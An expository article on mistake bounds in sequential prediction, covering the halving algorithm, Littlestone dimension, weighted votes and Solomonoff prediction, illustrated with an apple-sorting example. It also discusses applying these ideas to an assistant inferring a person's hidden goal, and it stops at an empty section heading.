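# Mistake bounds in sequential prediction: the halving algorithm, its descendants, and acting on a hidden goal

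## Predicting in rounds and counting mistakes

Sequential prediction, also called online learning, is a branch of learning theory that studies a learner that answers questions one at a time and finds out after each answer whether it was right. There is no separate training period, and the learner is judged by its total number of wrong answers, counted from the first question. The central results guarantee that this total stays below a fixed number, no matter which questions are asked or how many.

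### The protocol and its terms

Suppose a new worker in a packing shed has to sort apples into large and small. A scale shows each apple's size as a whole number from 1 to 7. The foreman counts an apple as large if its number is at or above some cut-off, but has never told the worker what the cut-off is. It could be any whole number from 1 to 8, where 8 would mean that no apple is large. Each apple makes one round, and a round has four steps:

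1. A case arrives. (The worker picks up an apple and reads the scale.)
2. The learner predicts. (The worker puts the apple in one of the two boxes.)
3. The learner sees the right answer. (The foreman points to the correct box.)
4. The learner updates, which means that it may answer later cases differently in the light of this one.

The learner must predict before it sees the answer. In Littlestone's (1988) *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, the learner is told only whether its prediction was correct. If there are two possible answers, a wrong prediction still reveals the correct one, but with three or more it only rules one out.

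The remaining terms describe what the learner knows and how to score it.

- The *target* is the rule that decides which answer is right in every round. Here it might be "large from 5 upwards".
- A *candidate* is a rule that the learner considers might be the target, and the *class*, written H, is the set of all candidates at the start. The worker's class has eight members, one for each cut-off.
- The *version space* is the set of candidates that agree with everything observed so far. Once an apple of size 4 has turned out to be small, only the cut-offs 5, 6, 7 and 8 remain in it.
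- A problem is *realizable* if some candidate in the class is right in every round. The worker's problem stops being realizable if the foreman also goes by colour.
- The *adversary* is an imagined opponent who picks the cases and the target to cause as many mistakes as possible. A foreman who knew the worker's habits, and handed over exactly the apples that the worker would misjudge, would be one.
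- A *mistake bound* is a number that the learner's total mistakes never exceed, for any target in the class and any order of cases. A worker who always sorts by some cut-off still in the version space has a mistake bound of seven, because each mistake rules out at least the cut-off just used and the true one always survives.
- *Regret* is how much worse the learner does in total than a stated comparator. If the best of several experienced sorters would have made 10 mistakes on a season's apples and the worker made 14, the worker's regret is 4.

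Let M(A, H) be the largest number of mistakes that learner A makes over all targets in H and all sequences of cases. Any number at least as large as M(A, H) is a mistake bound for A on H. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so a worker with a bound of seven makes at most seven mistakes over an entire career.

The worker can lower the mistake bound from seven to three by taking a majority vote among the surviving cut-offs, which is the halving algorithm. A deterministic learner always gives the same answer after the same history, and the smallest mistake bound that any such learner can guarantee for a class is the Littlestone dimension of that class. All of these bounds assume a realizable problem, meaning that some candidate is right every time. When no candidate is, researchers study regret instead, usually measured against *experts*, which are sources of predictions that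 may themselves be wrong.

### Assuming nothing about the cases

Littlestone's bounds hold even if an adversary selects and orders the cases. One practical reason to want such a strong guarantee is that, as Kanade points out in *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, independent training examples are not always available, and the process that generates the data may change over time. The shed, for example, may buy from a different orchard next month. A bound that holds for the worst sequence holds for every sequence, so people can rely on it without first establishing where the cases came from.

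The drawback of this freedom is that the bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone gives the example of a sequence that repeats one case arbitrarily many times before moving on to cases that the learner cannot yet answer. So a worker who has been right ten thousand times in a row may have seen only apples of size 2.

The worst case can also be far worse than anything a realistic source of cases would produce. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) proves that, for some class of rules over strings of n bits, an unrestricted adversary can force any learner to make at least 2ⁿ/2 mistakes. For n = 20, that is more than half a million. Against an adversary of limited size s (a measure of its computing resources), a learner only modestly larger than the adversary makes on the order of s log s mistakes on the same class by answering 0 by default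 and storing the exceptions. The proof finds the class by choosing rules at random, so it does not show that the classes people care about behave this way, but it does show how much a bound can depend on the adversary's unlimited power.

A milder concession is to announce all the cases in advance and let the adversary choose only the answers. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) cites a result by Hanneke, Moran and Shafer that the best achievable number of mistakes over T rounds then either stays constant, grows in proportion to log T, or equals T, depending on the class. For classes of the last kind, the adversary can still force a mistake in every round.

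Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, instead assumed that the learner receives random positive examples of the target, drawn from a fixed but arbitrary probability distribution, and can use an oracle to classify any example it submits. The learner succeeded if, with high probability, it produced a rule that accepted no negative examples and rejected only a small fraction of the positive ones. *Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory* (Gavaldá, López-Valdés and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version now standard, in which the learner receives random labelled examples of both kinds. It must reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so this is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. A mistake bound is a stronger guarantee, and Kanade shows how to convert it into a PAC guarantee. A learner with mistake bound B that changes its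 rule only after a mistake is given random examples until it has made all B mistakes or has answered (1/ε) ln(B/δ) examples in a row correctly. A rule with error above ε would get through such a run with probability at most δ/B, so the chance that any of the learner's successive rules does so despite having error above ε is at most δ. With B = 10, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the run is 139 examples long. There is no general conversion in the other direction, because cut-offs on a continuous scale are learnable from random samples, yet an adversary can force endless mistakes on them.

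### Early history

The mistake-counting model is older than Valiant's. Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972), in a short Russian note, *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, studied how to predict the next value of an unknown function from the values so far. The learner knows only that the function is on a given, possibly infinite list of computable functions. Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, in a later English survey, *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, describe the method as a weighted vote. Each function on the list has a weight, and the learner predicts the value with the largest total weight among the functions that fit the values so far. If the unknown function is the n-th on the list, the learner makes about log₂ n errors.

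Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a learner that asks questions. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is the target. The teacher either says yes or returns a counterexample, a case on which the proposal and the target disagree. In her poker example, the target is the rule for which of two hands wins. If the learner proposes that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, the teacher can reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. Angluin showed that with N candidate rules, a learner that proposes the majority opinion needs only about log₂ N queries. She called this a special case of the 1972 result.

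Littlestone's paper appeared directly before hers in the same volume of *Machine Learning*. Littlestone focused on the number of mistakes, defined the best achievable bound for a class, and acknowledged that the model was essentially the one from 1972. Later papers differ in whom they credit. Maass and Turán name all three sources for the basic model, while *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* attributes the mistake-bound model to Littlestone.

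Littlestone also proved that counting equivalence queries is almost the same as counting mistakes. A deterministic learner's current predictions for all possible next cases form a rule, which can be submitted as an equivalence query. Any counterexample is a case the learner would have got wrong, so it counts as one mistake. A learner with mistake bound B therefore finds the target within B + 1 queries, the last of which only confirms it. Conversely, a learner can predict with a query method's current proposal until it makes a mistake, then return that case to the method as a counterexample, so it never makes more mistakes than the method makes queries.

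The first conversion works only if the learner may propose rules from outside the class. In the class where each candidate labels exactly one n-bit string "yes", a learner that predicts "no" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the target. This learner starts with the rule "always no", which is outside the class. Angluin showed that a learner that may propose only candidates can need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each failed proposal may eliminate only itself.

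With equivalence queries, too, an adversary usually chooses the counterexample. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) considers other ways of choosing it. It reports a 2021 result by Gluch and Urbanke that when counterexamples come at random from an unknown distribution, the number of queries needed to reach error ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

### Why the class must leave something out

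The worker's bound of seven depended on knowing that the foreman uses a cut-off. Without some such restriction, a deterministic learner can be wrong in every round, as Topics in Learning Theory's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorem* (2026) proves. Suppose every case is different, and in each round an adversary waits for the prediction and then declares the opposite answer right. Because no case repeats, a single target can fit all of these answers. If the learner answers 1, 0 and 1 on cases a, b and c, the target gives them 0, 1 and 0.

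The adversary gains nothing by choosing the target during the game instead of before it. A deterministic learner's replies follow from its history, so anyone who knew the learner could work them out and fix the same target before the first round. Randomness helps the learner a little, since guessing by coin toss would make it right half the time on average, though it would learn nothing.

If every labelling is possible, past answers carry no information about new cases. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label seven sizes of apple as large or small. After the worker has seen the answers for six sizes, two labellings remain, and they disagree about the seventh. A deterministic learner can guarantee at most one mistake per size by memorising each answer, but it can't guarantee fewer. Knowing that the foreman uses a cut-off excludes 120 of the 128 labellings, and the worker can infer that a 3 is small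 from learning that a 4 is small only because those labellings are excluded.

Even when a class excludes most labellings, the number of mistakes can be unlimited. Suppose the scale can show any real number between 0 and 1, and the cut-off can be any real number too. The adversary presents an apple of size 0.5 and contradicts whatever the learner says. If the adversary calls the apple small, the cut-off must be higher, so the next apple is 0.25 larger. If it calls the apple large, the next is 0.25 smaller. Each later step is half the one before. The learner is wrong every time, and the sizes converge on a cut-off that fits every answer given. Topics in Learning Theory restores a finite bound by allowing only cut-offs on a grid of 2r + 1 values, which reduces the number of mistakes to the order of log r.

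A smaller class therefore gives a better bound but raises the risk of leaving out the target. The theory has no rule for choosing the class, so whoever sets up the problem has to know enough about it to name one that contains the target.

### From answers to actions

The learner's answer in this protocol can be an action instead of a description of the case. For example, an assistant might act for a person without being told the person's goal. In each round, the assistant sees a situation and acts, the goal determines which action was right, and the person's response corrects the assistant. The goal takes the place of the target, and the set G of goals the person might have takes the place of H. The claim at issue is that choosing actions for someone whose goal is hidden is therefore also prediction in rounds, so an assistant can have a mistake bound just as the apple sorter does.

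Something close to this is true in some simple settings. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a person chooses repeatedly among options with different average payoffs. The person knows which is best and picks it more often than any other, though not every time. A robot that just copies the person's most frequent choice has finite expected regret, no matter how many rounds they play. But this guarantee holds only on average, and it requires the person's choices to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is the kind of assumption mistake bounds don't need.

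Four points are in dispute. The first is what the person reveals after an action. The foreman points to the right box, but in the model of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees what the person does, responds, and then learns only the reward for that response. It cannot tell what another response would have earned, and the person's preference may change from round to round. The second is whether the true goal is among the candidates, since a mistake bound guarantees nothing if G omits it. The third is whether a mistake can be undone. An apple in the wrong box can be moved to the right one, but an assistant with a bound of three may do irreparable damage with its first mistake. The fourth is whether the method can be computed, because a direct majority vote requires checking every surviving candidate in every round, and a person might have far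 more possible goals than eight cut-offs.

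## The halving algorithm and its guarantee

### The algorithm and its proof

The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote among the candidates in the version space. In its basic form it works for any finite class H of rules with two possible answers. The version space starts as the whole of H, and each round has four steps:

1. The learner reads the case and works out which answer each candidate in the version space gives.
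2. The learner predicts the answer that most of these candidates give. In a tie, it may predict either.
3. The learner sees the right answer.
4. The learner removes every candidate that gave a different answer.

If the problem is realizable, this learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. The proof follows the size of the version space:

1. Before the first round, the version space has |H| members.
2. It never grows, because step 4 only removes candidates.
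3. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the members gave that wrong answer, and step 4 removes them all. Each mistake therefore leaves at most half of the version space.
4. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2ᴹ members remain.
5. The target is right in every round, so step 4 never removes it, and at least one member always remains.
6. Therefore 1 ≤ |H|/2ᴹ, which means that M ≤ log₂|H|.

Since mistakes come in whole numbers, the bound rounds down. It is 3 for the apple sorter's eight cut-offs, 9 for a thousand candidates and 19 for a million.

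The argument uses only the rounds in which the learner makes a mistake, so, as Littlestone observed, the bound also holds for a learner that updates the version space only after mistakes. The worker could forget every apple except those that went into the wrong box, of which there are at most three.

A learner that updates in every round can do better than the original bound suggests, because correct predictions also remove candidates. *Online classification* (Zhang, 2019) proves the bound by showing that the number of mistakes in each round (0 or 1) is at most the decrease in log₂ of the size of the version space. The learner can therefore recalculate its guarantee at any time. If the first five apples have sizes 1 to 5 and the worker correctly calls each of them small, only three of the eight cut-offs remain. The worker will then make at most one more mistake, since log₂ 3 is about 1.6.

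### Following a single candidate

A learner can also follow any one candidate in the version space instead of taking a vote, as the worker with a mistake bound of seven does. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) calls this learner Consistent, and its mistake bound for a class H is |H| − 1. For a thousand candidates, that bound is 999, compared with 9 for the halving algorithm.

The worker sorting apples can make all seven of the mistakes that this bound allows. Suppose the worker always uses the lowest surviving cut-off, and the foreman's cut-off is 8, so that no apple is large. The foreman hands over apples of sizes 1 to 7 in order. The worker uses cut-off 1 to call the first apple large, and this mistake rules out only cut-off 1. The worker then uses cut-off 2 to call the second apple large, and the same thing happens with every apple up to size 7. A worker who took majority votes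 would make at most one mistake on the same apples. At size 1, seven of the eight cut-offs give "small", and "small" keeps its majority until size 7, when only two cut-offs remain and the vote is tied.

A good way of choosing which single candidate to follow can make up for not voting. *Computational Learning Theory (Part 2)* (Craven and Page, 2018) gives the example of learning which sports someone likes from seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the sport takes place on snow or involves a ball. A rule may require, forbid or ignore each feature, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 rules, plus one that rejects every sport. The FIND-S algorithm always follows the strictest rule that fits the answers so far. It begins by rejecting everything, and after its first mistake it takes all seven conditions from the sport that the person liked. It never accepts a sport that the person dislikes, because its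 rule is at least as strict as the target. Each later mistake must therefore be a liked sport that breaks at least one condition, and the algorithm drops every condition that the sport breaks.

FIND-S makes at most eight mistakes, compared with the halving bound of 11 for 2,188 rules, and it tracks one rule instead of taking a vote among up to 2,188. The bound of |H| − 1 applies to a learner that picks arbitrarily among the remaining candidates.

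### Forcing three mistakes

In the apple-sorting example, an adversarial foreman can force a worker who follows the majority vote to make as many mistakes as the bound allows. The foreman shows an apple of size 4, which splits the eight cut-offs evenly, and contradicts whatever the worker answers. The foreman then does the same with an apple whose size evenly splits the remaining cut-offs, and so on. In the table, the worker breaks ties by saying "large".

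| Round | Size | Cut-offs that give "large" | Cut-offs that give "small" | Worker's answer | Right answer | Cut-offs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | large | small | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | large | small | 7, 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | large | small | 8 |

After the third mistake only cut-off 8 remains, and the worker is never wrong again.

Breaking the ties differently would not help. If the worker had called the first apple small, the foreman would have called it large and shown an apple of size 2 next. Whatever the worker says, the foreman has another apple that splits the surviving cut-offs evenly, until three mistakes have reduced eight cut-offs to one. The same plan works against any deterministic learner, so no such learner can guarantee fewer than three mistakes on this class. (On some other classes, the best learner can guarantee fewer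 mistakes than halving.)

The majority voter makes about twice as many mistakes in the worst case as on average. *Прогнозирование следующего значения функции* (Podnieks 1981, in Russian; "Predicting the next value of a function") fixes the order of the cases and averages the mistakes over every possible target. The majority voter then makes at most ½ log₂|H| mistakes on average. If the apples come in the order 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7 and ties go to "large", the worker makes three mistakes when the cut-off is 8 and none when it is 1. The average over the eight cut-offs is 1.5.

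A randomized learner can get close to this average for every target, provided that whoever chooses the apples cannot foresee its random choices. Suppose the worker follows one surviving cut-off drawn at random in each round. If a share x of the version space gives the right answer, the chance of a mistake is 1 − x, which is at most ln(1/x), and the version space shrinks to x times its size. Summing over all rounds gives at most ln|H| expected mistakes, or about 2.1 for eight cut-offs. Podnieks found that drawing three candidates and taking their majority lowers the bound to about 0.5005 log₂|H|. Larger panels have weaker guarantees, with a factor of 0.5173 for five candidates and 0.5551 for nine. The factor approaches 1 as the panel grows, because a large random panel nearly always votes the same way as the whole version space, which makes it predictable again.

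### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, the most popular answer may have the support of less than half the version space. The log₂|H| bound still holds if the learner sees the right answer after each round.

Suppose the learner predicts an answer given by *a* candidates, and the right answer is a different one, given by *b* candidates. The learner chose the most popular answer, so *a* ≥ *b*. Each candidate gives only one answer, so *a* + *b* is at most the size of the version space. Therefore *b*, the number of candidates that survive, is at most half that size.

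Suppose, for example, the packing shed adds a box for medium apples. The foreman now has one cut-off where medium begins and another where large begins, and if the two are equal, no apple is medium. There are 36 such pairs of cut-offs. An apple of size 4 is medium under 16 of them, small under 10 and large under 10. The worker says "medium", though fewer than half of the pairs agree. If the foreman points to the box for large apples, only 10 of the 36 pairs remain. The bound for this class is five mistakes.

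The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers, which can even be infinite. The method that Podnieks attributes to Barzdiņš predicts natural numbers by this kind of plurality vote, with the same guarantee. For k answers, *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) uses a cruder count, which relies only on each mistake removing the candidates that gave the wrong prediction, at least 1/k of those remaining. For a thousand candidates and ten answers, this gives a bound of 65 mistakes instead of 9.

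The cruder count applies when the learner hears only that it was wrong. If the foreman had said "not medium" without pointing to a box, 20 of the 36 pairs would have remained, which is more than half.

### Weighted votes

If a learner has reason to think some candidates are more likely than others, it can give each candidate h a prior weight p(h) before the first round, with the weights adding up to at most 1. In each round, it predicts the answer whose supporting candidates have the greatest total weight, then removes the candidates that were wrong, as before.

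The proof now follows the total weight of the version space instead of its size. This total starts at no more than 1, and each mistake at least halves it. It never falls below p(h), the weight of the target h, because h stays in the version space with its weight unchanged. So after M mistakes, p(h) ≤ 1/2ᴹ, and the learner makes at most log₂(1/p(h)) mistakes. If all candidates have weight 1/|H|, this is the original bound.

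Suppose a colleague tells the worker that the cut-off is probably 5. The worker gives cut-off 5 a weight of 1/2 and each of the other seven a weight of 1/14. If the colleague is right, the worker makes at most one mistake. If the colleague is wrong, the bound is log₂ 14, which rounds down to three mistakes, the same as with equal weights.

The weights don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the bound holds for each target separately. If the target has a weight of 1/2ᵐ or more, the algorithm makes at most m mistakes. But the weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 2ᵐ candidates can have a weight that large.

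Weights also let the learner handle an infinite class, provided that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hutter, for example, weights the i-th candidate by 1/(i + 1)². These weights add up to less than 1, and if the i-th candidate is the target, the learner makes at most 2 log₂(i + 1) mistakes. For the thousandth candidate, that is at most 19 mistakes. A learner that always followed the first consistent candidate on the list could make 999.

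This also explains why the 1972 result of Barzdiņš and Freivald gives a bound of about log₂ n errors for the n-th function on a list, rather than exactly log₂ n. Weights of 1/n would give the exact bound, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the weights have to shrink a little faster than 1/n.

For an infinite class, the guarantee depends on which candidate is the target. Suppose apple sizes can be any real number between 0 and 1, and the worker knows that the cut-off is a fraction. The fractions can be listed, so each can have a positive weight and a finite bound. But no single bound holds for every fraction, so the class has no mistake bound in the strict sense. This is because a foreman who keeps halving the step between apples can force any number of mistakes. If the foreman never stopped, the sizes would converge on a cut-off that is not a fraction.

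### Solomonoff's prior and Hutter's bounds

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, leads to the same kind of vote over a far larger class. The candidates are all the computer programs that print a sequence of symbols, and the learner has to predict the next symbol from the ones so far. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves its weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.

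Solomonoff's universal prior M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the sequence x. These programs are the version space after the learner has seen x, so a learner that predicts the symbol a with the largest M(xa) is using weighted halving. If some program of ℓ bits prints the whole sequence, the learner makes at most ℓ mistakes, even if the sequence is infinite. For example, if a program of 500 bits prints the binary digits of π, the learner gets at most 500 of them wrong. The choice of programming language changes program lengths by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence.

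Solomonoff himself proved a slightly different result in 1978. He bounded the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities for sequences that may be partly random. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, pointed out that this bound alone does not rule out infinitely many errors. If the probability of an error in round n were 1/n, the probabilities would add up to infinity, although their squares have a finite sum. Hutter proved that the number of errors is finite on every sequence that a program can print.

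Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended this to any finite set of symbols and any weights. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors on average, and the true distribution has weight w, the learner's expected errors exceed E by at most 2 ln(1/w) + 2√(E ln(1/w)). For example, with eight equally weighted distributions and an informed predictor that makes 100 errors on average, the learner averages at most about 33 more. For a deterministic sequence, E is 0 and the bound is 2 ln(1/w), about 39% higher than the halving bound.

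Hutter then closed this gap in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, using essentially the halving proof in logarithms. When a prediction is wrong, the right symbol had at most half of the remaining weight, so −log₂ of its share is at least 1. These values add up to at most log₂(1/w) over the whole sequence, so there can be at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. For equal weights, some classes force exactly this many mistakes, so no smaller bound holds in general.

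Solomonoff's learner needs only a weak form of realizability, which is that some program prints the sequence. Hutter argues that this class includes all of today's valid physical theories, so a sequence outside it would be a remarkable discovery. The assumption can still fail, because an adversary who contradicted every prediction forever would produce a sequence that no program prints. Even when the assumption holds, the shortest program may be a billion bits long, and the bound is then a billion mistakes.

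Nobody can run the vote exactly either, because counting the votes requires knowing which programs will eventually print another symbol, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Podnieks (1977) proved in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* that even for an ordinary list of computable functions, a method with about log₂ n errors needs time doubly exponential in the round number.

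The proof is also hard to extend from predictions to actions. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers an agent that acts, receives a reward, and uses similar weights to estimate the reward for each action. In prediction, the weights of all possible answers add up to a single total, so if a wrong answer has the most weight, the right answer has at most half the total. For the agent, the weights behind "reward" and "no reward" add up to 1 separately for each action, so an error need not halve the remaining weight. The proof guarantees only that each error eliminates at least one program, which gives a bound of about 2ᴷ errors, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. With K = 20, that is about a million errors instead of 20. The weakness may be in the proof and not in the agent, since the paper has no example in which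 the agent makes more than on the order of K errors.

### Timing, cost and realizability

Like any mistake bound, the halving algorithm's bound allows mistakes to come late. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) notes that a bound on the total errors of Solomonoff's predictor guarantees nothing about its next prediction after a given number of observations.

The learner can, however, detect when it might be wrong. When all the candidates in the version space give the same answer, that answer is right because the target is one of them, so mistakes occur only when the candidates disagree. The worker could therefore avoid all mistakes by asking the foreman about every disputed apple, but this might take many more than three questions. If the foreman hands over sizes 1 to 7 in order and all of them are small, the remaining cut-offs disagree about every apple, and each answer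 eliminates only one cut-off. The worker would ask seven questions to avoid at most one mistake.

The bound also counts every mistake equally. If the worst single mistake costs £100, three mistakes can cost £300, and a majority vote ignores which error would be more expensive. The learner in Hutter's paper on general loss takes this into account by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under its current weights. If a learner that knew the target would lose nothing, the total loss is at most 2 ln(1/w) times the largest possible single loss. For eight equally weighted candidates this is about £416, so the guarantee is weaker than the one for a majority vote, even though the choices are more sensible. Both guarantees grow in proportion to the worst single loss, so they are of little use if one mistake could be ruinous. Hutter's result also assumes that the learner's actions do not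 influence what happens next.

Finally, the proof needs the target to survive every round. The halving algorithm permanently removes a candidate after one disagreement, so a single wrong correction can eliminate the target. Suppose the foreman's cut-off is 3, but the foreman mistakenly calls an apple of size 4 small. The worker removes cut-offs 1 to 4, including the true one. The next apple has size 5. Three of the four remaining cut-offs give "small", so the worker says "small", and the foreman correctly says "large". Only cut-off 5 is left, so the worker will wrongly call apples of sizes 3 and 4 small. When one of these arrives and the foreman calls it large, the version space becomes empty and there is no majority to follow.

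## The fewest mistakes any learner can guarantee

The halving bound of log₂|H| depends only on the number of candidates, so it can be far higher than the number of mistakes a learner has to make. For example, if each candidate gives "yes" on exactly one case, a learner never needs to make more than one mistake. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives an extreme version with one candidate for every real number, which makes the halving bound infinite. The apple sorter's eight cut-offs, however, can force three mistakes, the most the bound allows. The difference is how long an adversary can keep both answers possible, which Littlestone found a way to measure.

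### Mistake trees

A *mistake tree* is a plan for an adversary. At the top is a case with two branches, one for each answer. Each branch leads to another case with two branches of its own, and so on down to the last level. The adversary presents the top case, decides which answer is right, and follows that answer's branch to the next case, so later cases can depend on earlier answers.

In the apple-sorting example, the foreman's plan has size 4 at the top. The next apple is size 2 if the 4 was large and size 6 if it was small, and the third level has sizes 1, 3, 5 and 7.

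A class *shatters* a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some candidate gives all the answers along that path. The eight cut-offs shatter the foreman's tree because each of its eight paths fits exactly one cut-off. For example, if the 4 is small, the 6 is large and the 5 is small, the cut-off is 6.

The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. Every path through a complete tree passes through the same number of cases, which is the tree's depth. The dimension is infinite if the class shatters complete trees of every depth. A class with one candidate has dimension 0, because the candidate gives only one answer to any case. A class with two different candidates has dimension 1, because they disagree on some case, and shattering a complete tree of depth 2 requires at least four candidates.

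In 1988, Littlestone proved for finite classes that this depth is exactly the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee. *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) credits Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz with proving that the dimension determines which classes are learnable in this sense. It also notes that the dimension equals the 2-rank, a quantity from model theory, a branch of logic.

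### Forcing one mistake per level

Suppose a class shatters a complete tree of depth d. The adversary presents the case at the top, waits for the learner's answer, declares the opposite answer right, and follows the branch for that answer to the next case. Repeating this at every level forces d mistakes in d rounds. The adversary's answers are consistent because some candidate agrees with all d of them and can serve as the target. The foreman forced three mistakes on the majority voter by following the apple tree in this way.

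So no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes, and if the dimension is infinite, no deterministic learner has a finite mistake bound. The mistakes can all come at the start, so the best possible guarantee over n rounds is the smaller of n and d.

### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* never makes more than d mistakes. It keeps a version space as the halving algorithm does. When a case arrives, it divides the surviving candidates into those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no", and computes the Littlestone dimension of each group. It then predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension, or either answer in a tie. If the prediction is wrong, the learner is left with the other group, whose dimension is no larger.

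The proof follows the dimension of the version space, as the halving proof follows its size:

1. Let k be the dimension of the version space when some case x arrives.
2. The "yes" group and the "no" group cannot both have dimension k. If they did, each would shatter a complete tree of depth k. Placing x on top of the two trees would make a tree of depth k + 1 that the version space shatters, which contradicts step 1.
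3. The group with the smaller dimension therefore has dimension at most k − 1. In a tie, this is true of both groups.
4. If the prediction is wrong, this is the group that survives, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1.
5. Correct predictions can only remove candidates, which never raises the dimension.
6. The target always survives, so the dimension never falls below 0. It starts at d, so there are at most d mistakes.

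For cut-offs, a majority vote is already optimal, so the algorithm cannot improve on it. This is because a run of n neighbouring cut-offs has dimension log₂ n, rounded down, so the larger group never has the smaller dimension.

*Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a plan for writing such proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, describes the algorithm as a tree-based version of binary search and notes that the dimensions may be uncomputable for some classes. The theorem guarantees that a learner can make at most d mistakes, but it does not always provide one that can be run.

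### Nine candidates that defeat the majority vote

Littlestone also gave a class of nine candidates on which halving is not optimal. Suppose a host offers a guest one dish at a time and predicts whether the guest will eat it. The eight dishes are bread, five soups, olives and cheese. The host knows that the guest eats either one particular soup and nothing else, or bread and no soup, possibly with olives, cheese or both.

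| Candidates | Bread (x₀) | Soups (c₁ to c₅) | Olives (a) | Cheese (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | no | yes to one, different for each candidate | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | yes |

A host who follows the majority can make three mistakes. The first dish is bread, and five of the nine candidates give "no", so the host predicts "no", but the guest eats it. The four remaining candidates cover every combination of olives and cheese. Olives split them two against two, so an adversarial guest can contradict the host again. Cheese then splits the last two candidates, which allows the third mistake.

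The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts that the guest will eat the bread, because the four bread-eaters have dimension 2 and the five soup-eaters have dimension 1. The soup-eaters have dimension 1 because each soup separates only one of them from the rest, so a host who keeps predicting "no" makes at most one mistake on them. The host makes at most two mistakes in total, one of them on the bread if the guest refuses it, and all of them later if the guest eats it.

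The bound of two holds whichever dish comes first. A "yes" to a soup leaves one candidate, and a "yes" to olives or cheese leaves two, so each of these answers leaves dimension 1 or less, as does a "no" to bread. No dish can therefore be at the top of a tree of depth 3, and the dimension of the whole class is 2. The majority vote fails because it counts the soup-eaters, who are numerous but can be told apart with few mistakes.

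The same weakness can cause many more mistakes in larger classes. Suppose apples come in sizes 1 to 15, which allows 16 cut-offs, and the foreman also calls one specially marked apple large whatever its size. Let there be one possible marked apple for cut-off 1, two for cut-off 2, four for cut-off 3, and so on up to 32,768 for cut-off 16, all of them different. That makes 65,535 candidates, and the highest surviving cut-off always has more of them than all the lower ones together. If the foreman shows ordinary apples from size 15 down to size 1 and calls each one large, the majority vote is "small" every time, which makes 15 mistakes. A better learner gives each cut-off one vote on ordinary apples and calls every marked apple small until that is wrong. It makes at most four mistakes on ordinary apples and one on marked apples.

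### The VC dimension and the size of the class

Computing a Littlestone dimension can be hard, but two easier numbers bound it from either side. The lower one is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which governs how many random examples a PAC learner needs. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which the candidates produce every possible pattern of answers. For any class,

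VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log₂|H|.

For the first inequality, we take such a set of v cases and build a tree with the first case at the top, the second at every point on the next level, and so on. Each pattern comes from some candidate, so the class shatters this tree, which has depth v. The Littlestone dimension can be larger because a tree may use different cases on different branches.

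The second inequality holds because a complete tree of depth d has 2ᵈ paths, each fitted by a different candidate. Any two paths give opposite answers to the case where they separate, so no candidate fits both. The class therefore has at least 2ᵈ members.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | log₂ of the class size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every labelling of seven apple sizes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
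| Eight cut-offs | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Nine kinds of guest | 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| One "yes" among a million cases | 1 | 1 | 19.9 |
| One "yes" among the real numbers | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Any cut-off between 0 and 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1 however many there are, because no cut-off makes a 4 large and a 5 small. But each time the number of cut-offs doubles, the fewest mistakes any learner can guarantee goes up by one.

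When the VC dimension is close to the halving algorithm's mistake bound, the two give a good estimate of the smallest possible mistake bound without a search for mistake trees. Suppose each case has 1,024 possible features, and the target says "yes" if at least one of four particular features is present. There are about 45.5 billion ways to choose the four, so the halving algorithm makes at most 35 mistakes. Littlestone proved that with k relevant features out of n, the VC dimension is at least k times log₂(n/k), with the logarithm rounded down. Here that is 4 × 8 = 32, so the smallest mistake bound is between 32 and 35.

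### Cut-offs on a continuous scale

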